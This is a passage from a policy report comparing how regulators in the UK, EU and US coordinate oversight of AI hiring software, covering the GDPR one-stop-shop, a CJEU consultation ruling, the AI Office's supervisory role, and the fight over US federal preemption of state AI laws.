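Respondents generally welcomed the proposals, but several warned that accrediting auditors could be expensive, and a number opposed letting auditors share information with regulators, mainly because of security and privacy. Respondents also asked for clarity about compliance, and several wanted the DRCF to work more closely with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is not a member and took part only through a DRCF round table. The Commission's absence from the membership is a serious omission for hiring software. One of the forum's examples is a supermarket that uses facial recognition to check customers' ages and must avoid discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which none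 of the four members is responsible for enforcing.

The forum came closer to giving joint answers in April 2024, when it began a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A business with a new product could put one question to all four regulators and get a single informal reply. The forum published summaries of the replies so that others could learn from them, but the replies did not bind the regulators. In October 2025 it asked for views on AI agents, software that can carry out tasks with little supervision. The forum now mainly helps its members learn from one another and gives businesses a common point of contact. It cannot settle a dispute, and a member can leave or ignore it.

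### A lead authority under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, when a company processes personal data across borders within the EU, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. If the hiring company has its head office in Dublin and also recruits in Madrid, a rejected applicant there can complain to the Spanish authority, but Ireland's authority will normally lead the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides.

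This gives the company one main authority to deal with, but people who complain may wait a long time. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the campaign group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the processing of their data. Ireland's authority took until October 2021 to send its draft decisions to the others. The drafts accepted Meta's argument that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. Other authorities objected, and the Board overruled Ireland on this point. Ireland fined Meta €390 million at the end of December 2022, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

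The other authorities corrected what the Board considered a serious mistake, which a single regulator might have left in place. But they could act only after the lead authority had written a draft, and nothing forced that authority to write one quickly. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so one national authority handled a large share of the most important cases.

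A new law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, sets deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the others a draft decision, and can extend this to 27 months in the most complex cases. Even the extended deadline is 14 months shorter than Ireland took over the Meta complaints. The lead authority must also share its view of the main issues early, so that the others can object before it has finished its work. noyb thinks the procedure is too complicated and would slow down countries that already decide cases faster.

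The one-stop-shop is also limited to coordinating data protection authorities. An equality body in Madrid does not have to wait for a lead authority in Dublin, which has no say over Spanish labour law.

### A duty to consult

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts without their consent. It treated the practice as an abuse of Facebook's dominant position, partly because it believed the practice broke the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR, which in Facebook's case meant Ireland's authority.

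The Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in July 2023, in case C-252/21. It held that a competition authority may examine whether a dominant company complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. The Court then explained how the authority must proceed:

1. It must check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the conduct or something similar. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
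2. If it has doubts, or if a data protection authority is already looking into the matter, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision.
3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not reply or has no objection, the competition authority can continue.

The third step prevents a slow authority from blocking the others. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities before its decision, and none had objected.

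The Court based these steps on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which binds all national authorities. A labour inspectorate or equality body that needs to interpret the GDPR would therefore probably have to consult in the same way, though the judgment concerns only competition authorities. The Court did not say how long a "reasonable time" is.

Cases can still take years when regulators consult each other. The Bundeskartellamt closed its Meta case in October 2024, more than five years after its decision, when Meta had given users more control over how it combined their data. Consultation also doesn't guarantee that two authorities will want the same thing. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it made apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them. The competition authority had consulted CNIL, the French data protection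 authority, and accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but concluded that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate.

### The AI Office and national authorities

The AI Act originally gave the European Union's AI Office supervisory powers over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems under the Act. It also extended this role to cases where different companies in the same group developed the model and the system, and to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, for courts, and in products such as medical devices.

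Recruitment is not among these exceptions, so the vendor's supervisor depends on how it built its product.

| The scoring software | Who supervises the vendor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The vendor built it without a general-purpose model | The national authority |
| The vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model | The national authority |
| The vendor or its group also developed the general-purpose model | The AI Office |
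| It is part of a very large platform such as LinkedIn | The AI Office |

In all four cases a national authority supervises the hiring company, because the AI Office supervises an employer only if the employer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the software ranks women too low, the AI Office in Brussels may have to examine the vendor while a national authority examines the employer. A vendor would also change supervisors if it replaced another company's model with its own, even if applicants noticed no difference.

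The amendment adds some links between the two levels. A national authority that suspects a breach by a vendor the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Office must also notify a national authority before banning a product from that country's market. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

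But the amendment also limits how authorities can share their findings. According to its preamble, the Commission may use information from an investigation of a platform under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest platforms, so the restriction can apply within a single institution. It protects companies from having evidence they supplied for one purpose used for another, but officials may have to ask for the same documents twice.

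The arrangement is too new to have a track record. A central body avoids the one-stop-shop's dependence on the country where a company is headquartered, and it can concentrate scarce technical staff. But it shares a weakness with the one-stop-shop, because if the AI Office declines a request, no national authority can enforce the AI Act against that vendor instead.

### States and the federal government in the United States

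American law has a different dispute, over whether states may regulate AI at all. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has passed no general AI law, and states have written their own. Attempts to stop them have continued since the middle of 2025:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating similar wording again by November.
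- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In June 2026 a draft bill in the House proposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported.
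- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal consumer law.

None of the administration's moves is a federal statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has opposed each of them, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The argument about the president is strong, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law through binding regulations that Congress has authorised, but a policy statement is a much weaker basis for doing so. Even so, states can lose money or spend years in court before judges decide the question.

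Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had decided whether it was valid. The Act, which was close to the EU's risk-based approach, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

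The new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce results such as rankings or scores. An employer in Denver that uses the scoring software will have to tell applicants about it. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer must also describe the part it played, and the applicant can correct inaccurate personal data. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments have gone. Colorado thus replaced a risk-based law with a few fairly specific disclosure rules, and the law no longer makes the employer check whether the software discriminates.

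Federal pressure was not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already tried to amend the law twice in 2025, before the lawsuit. The FTC's July 2026 proposal still singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado had repealed it by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with colleagues from both parties. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, so Colorado's duties on employers would probably survive. State duties on vendors are less certain to survive, because that depends on how broadly courts read "developer".

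In November Trahan proposed turning the bill into "floor preemption", under which states could go further than federal law but not fall below it. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 30 days, California's 15-day deadline would still apply. If a state law were stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example requiring more audits but allowing more time to report incidents, somebody would have to decide which law protects people better. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which probably improves the chances of a floor. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

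### One regulator or several?

The main argument for having several regulators is that one can act when another does not. The Bundeskartellamt ruled against Facebook's use of data almost four years before Ireland decided noyb's 2018 complaints. In the United States, Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The state can enforce this ban even though President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give cases based on discriminatory effect low priority. Freeman and Rossi add that agencies with overlapping powers can compete and hold one another to account.

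The political scientist Martin Landau made a general version of this argument in 1969, comparing overlapping agencies to the backup systems in an aircraft. Suppose one authority has a 30% chance of detecting a biased hiring product. If two authorities each had that chance and worked independently, at least one would detect it 51% of the time, because both would miss it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

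But authorities don't always work independently. The political scientist Michael Ting showed in a 2003 mathematical model that agencies may do less if they expect others to do the work. If two authorities each halve their effort, and so each have a 15% chance of detecting the bias, together they will detect it about 28% of the time, slightly less often than one authority at full effort. Overlap therefore helps only if each authority is responsible for its own work and can't blame the other for inaction.

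A single regulator would have one interpretation of fairness, one set of forms and one team of specialists. Sharing specialists matters because few public bodies can afford engineers who understand machine learning. Small employers would benefit most, since they have no legal department to deal with several authorities. But merging regulators can hide conflicts between their duties inside one organisation. Britain's Financial Services Authority had to both protect bank customers and keep banks safe. The government divided these jobs between two regulators in 2013, partly because it thought one body had too much to do.

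For hiring software, the evidence supports involving several authorities, with one in the lead and a deadline for it to act. The GDPR shows the drawbacks of a lead authority without a deadline. The AI authority could examine the product first, since it can demand the vendor's test results, and the equality body could go ahead if the AI authority had not replied within, say, four months. The Court's judgment on Meta already allows something similar when a data protection authority fails to reply.

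A second authority is a useful backup only if it can get the evidence. Under the original Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies could ask companies directly for the documents that the Act requires. Since the 2026 amendment, they must request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but these differ between countries. Where those powers are weak, an equality body that suspects the market surveillance authority of neglecting a biased product will have to ask it for the documents.
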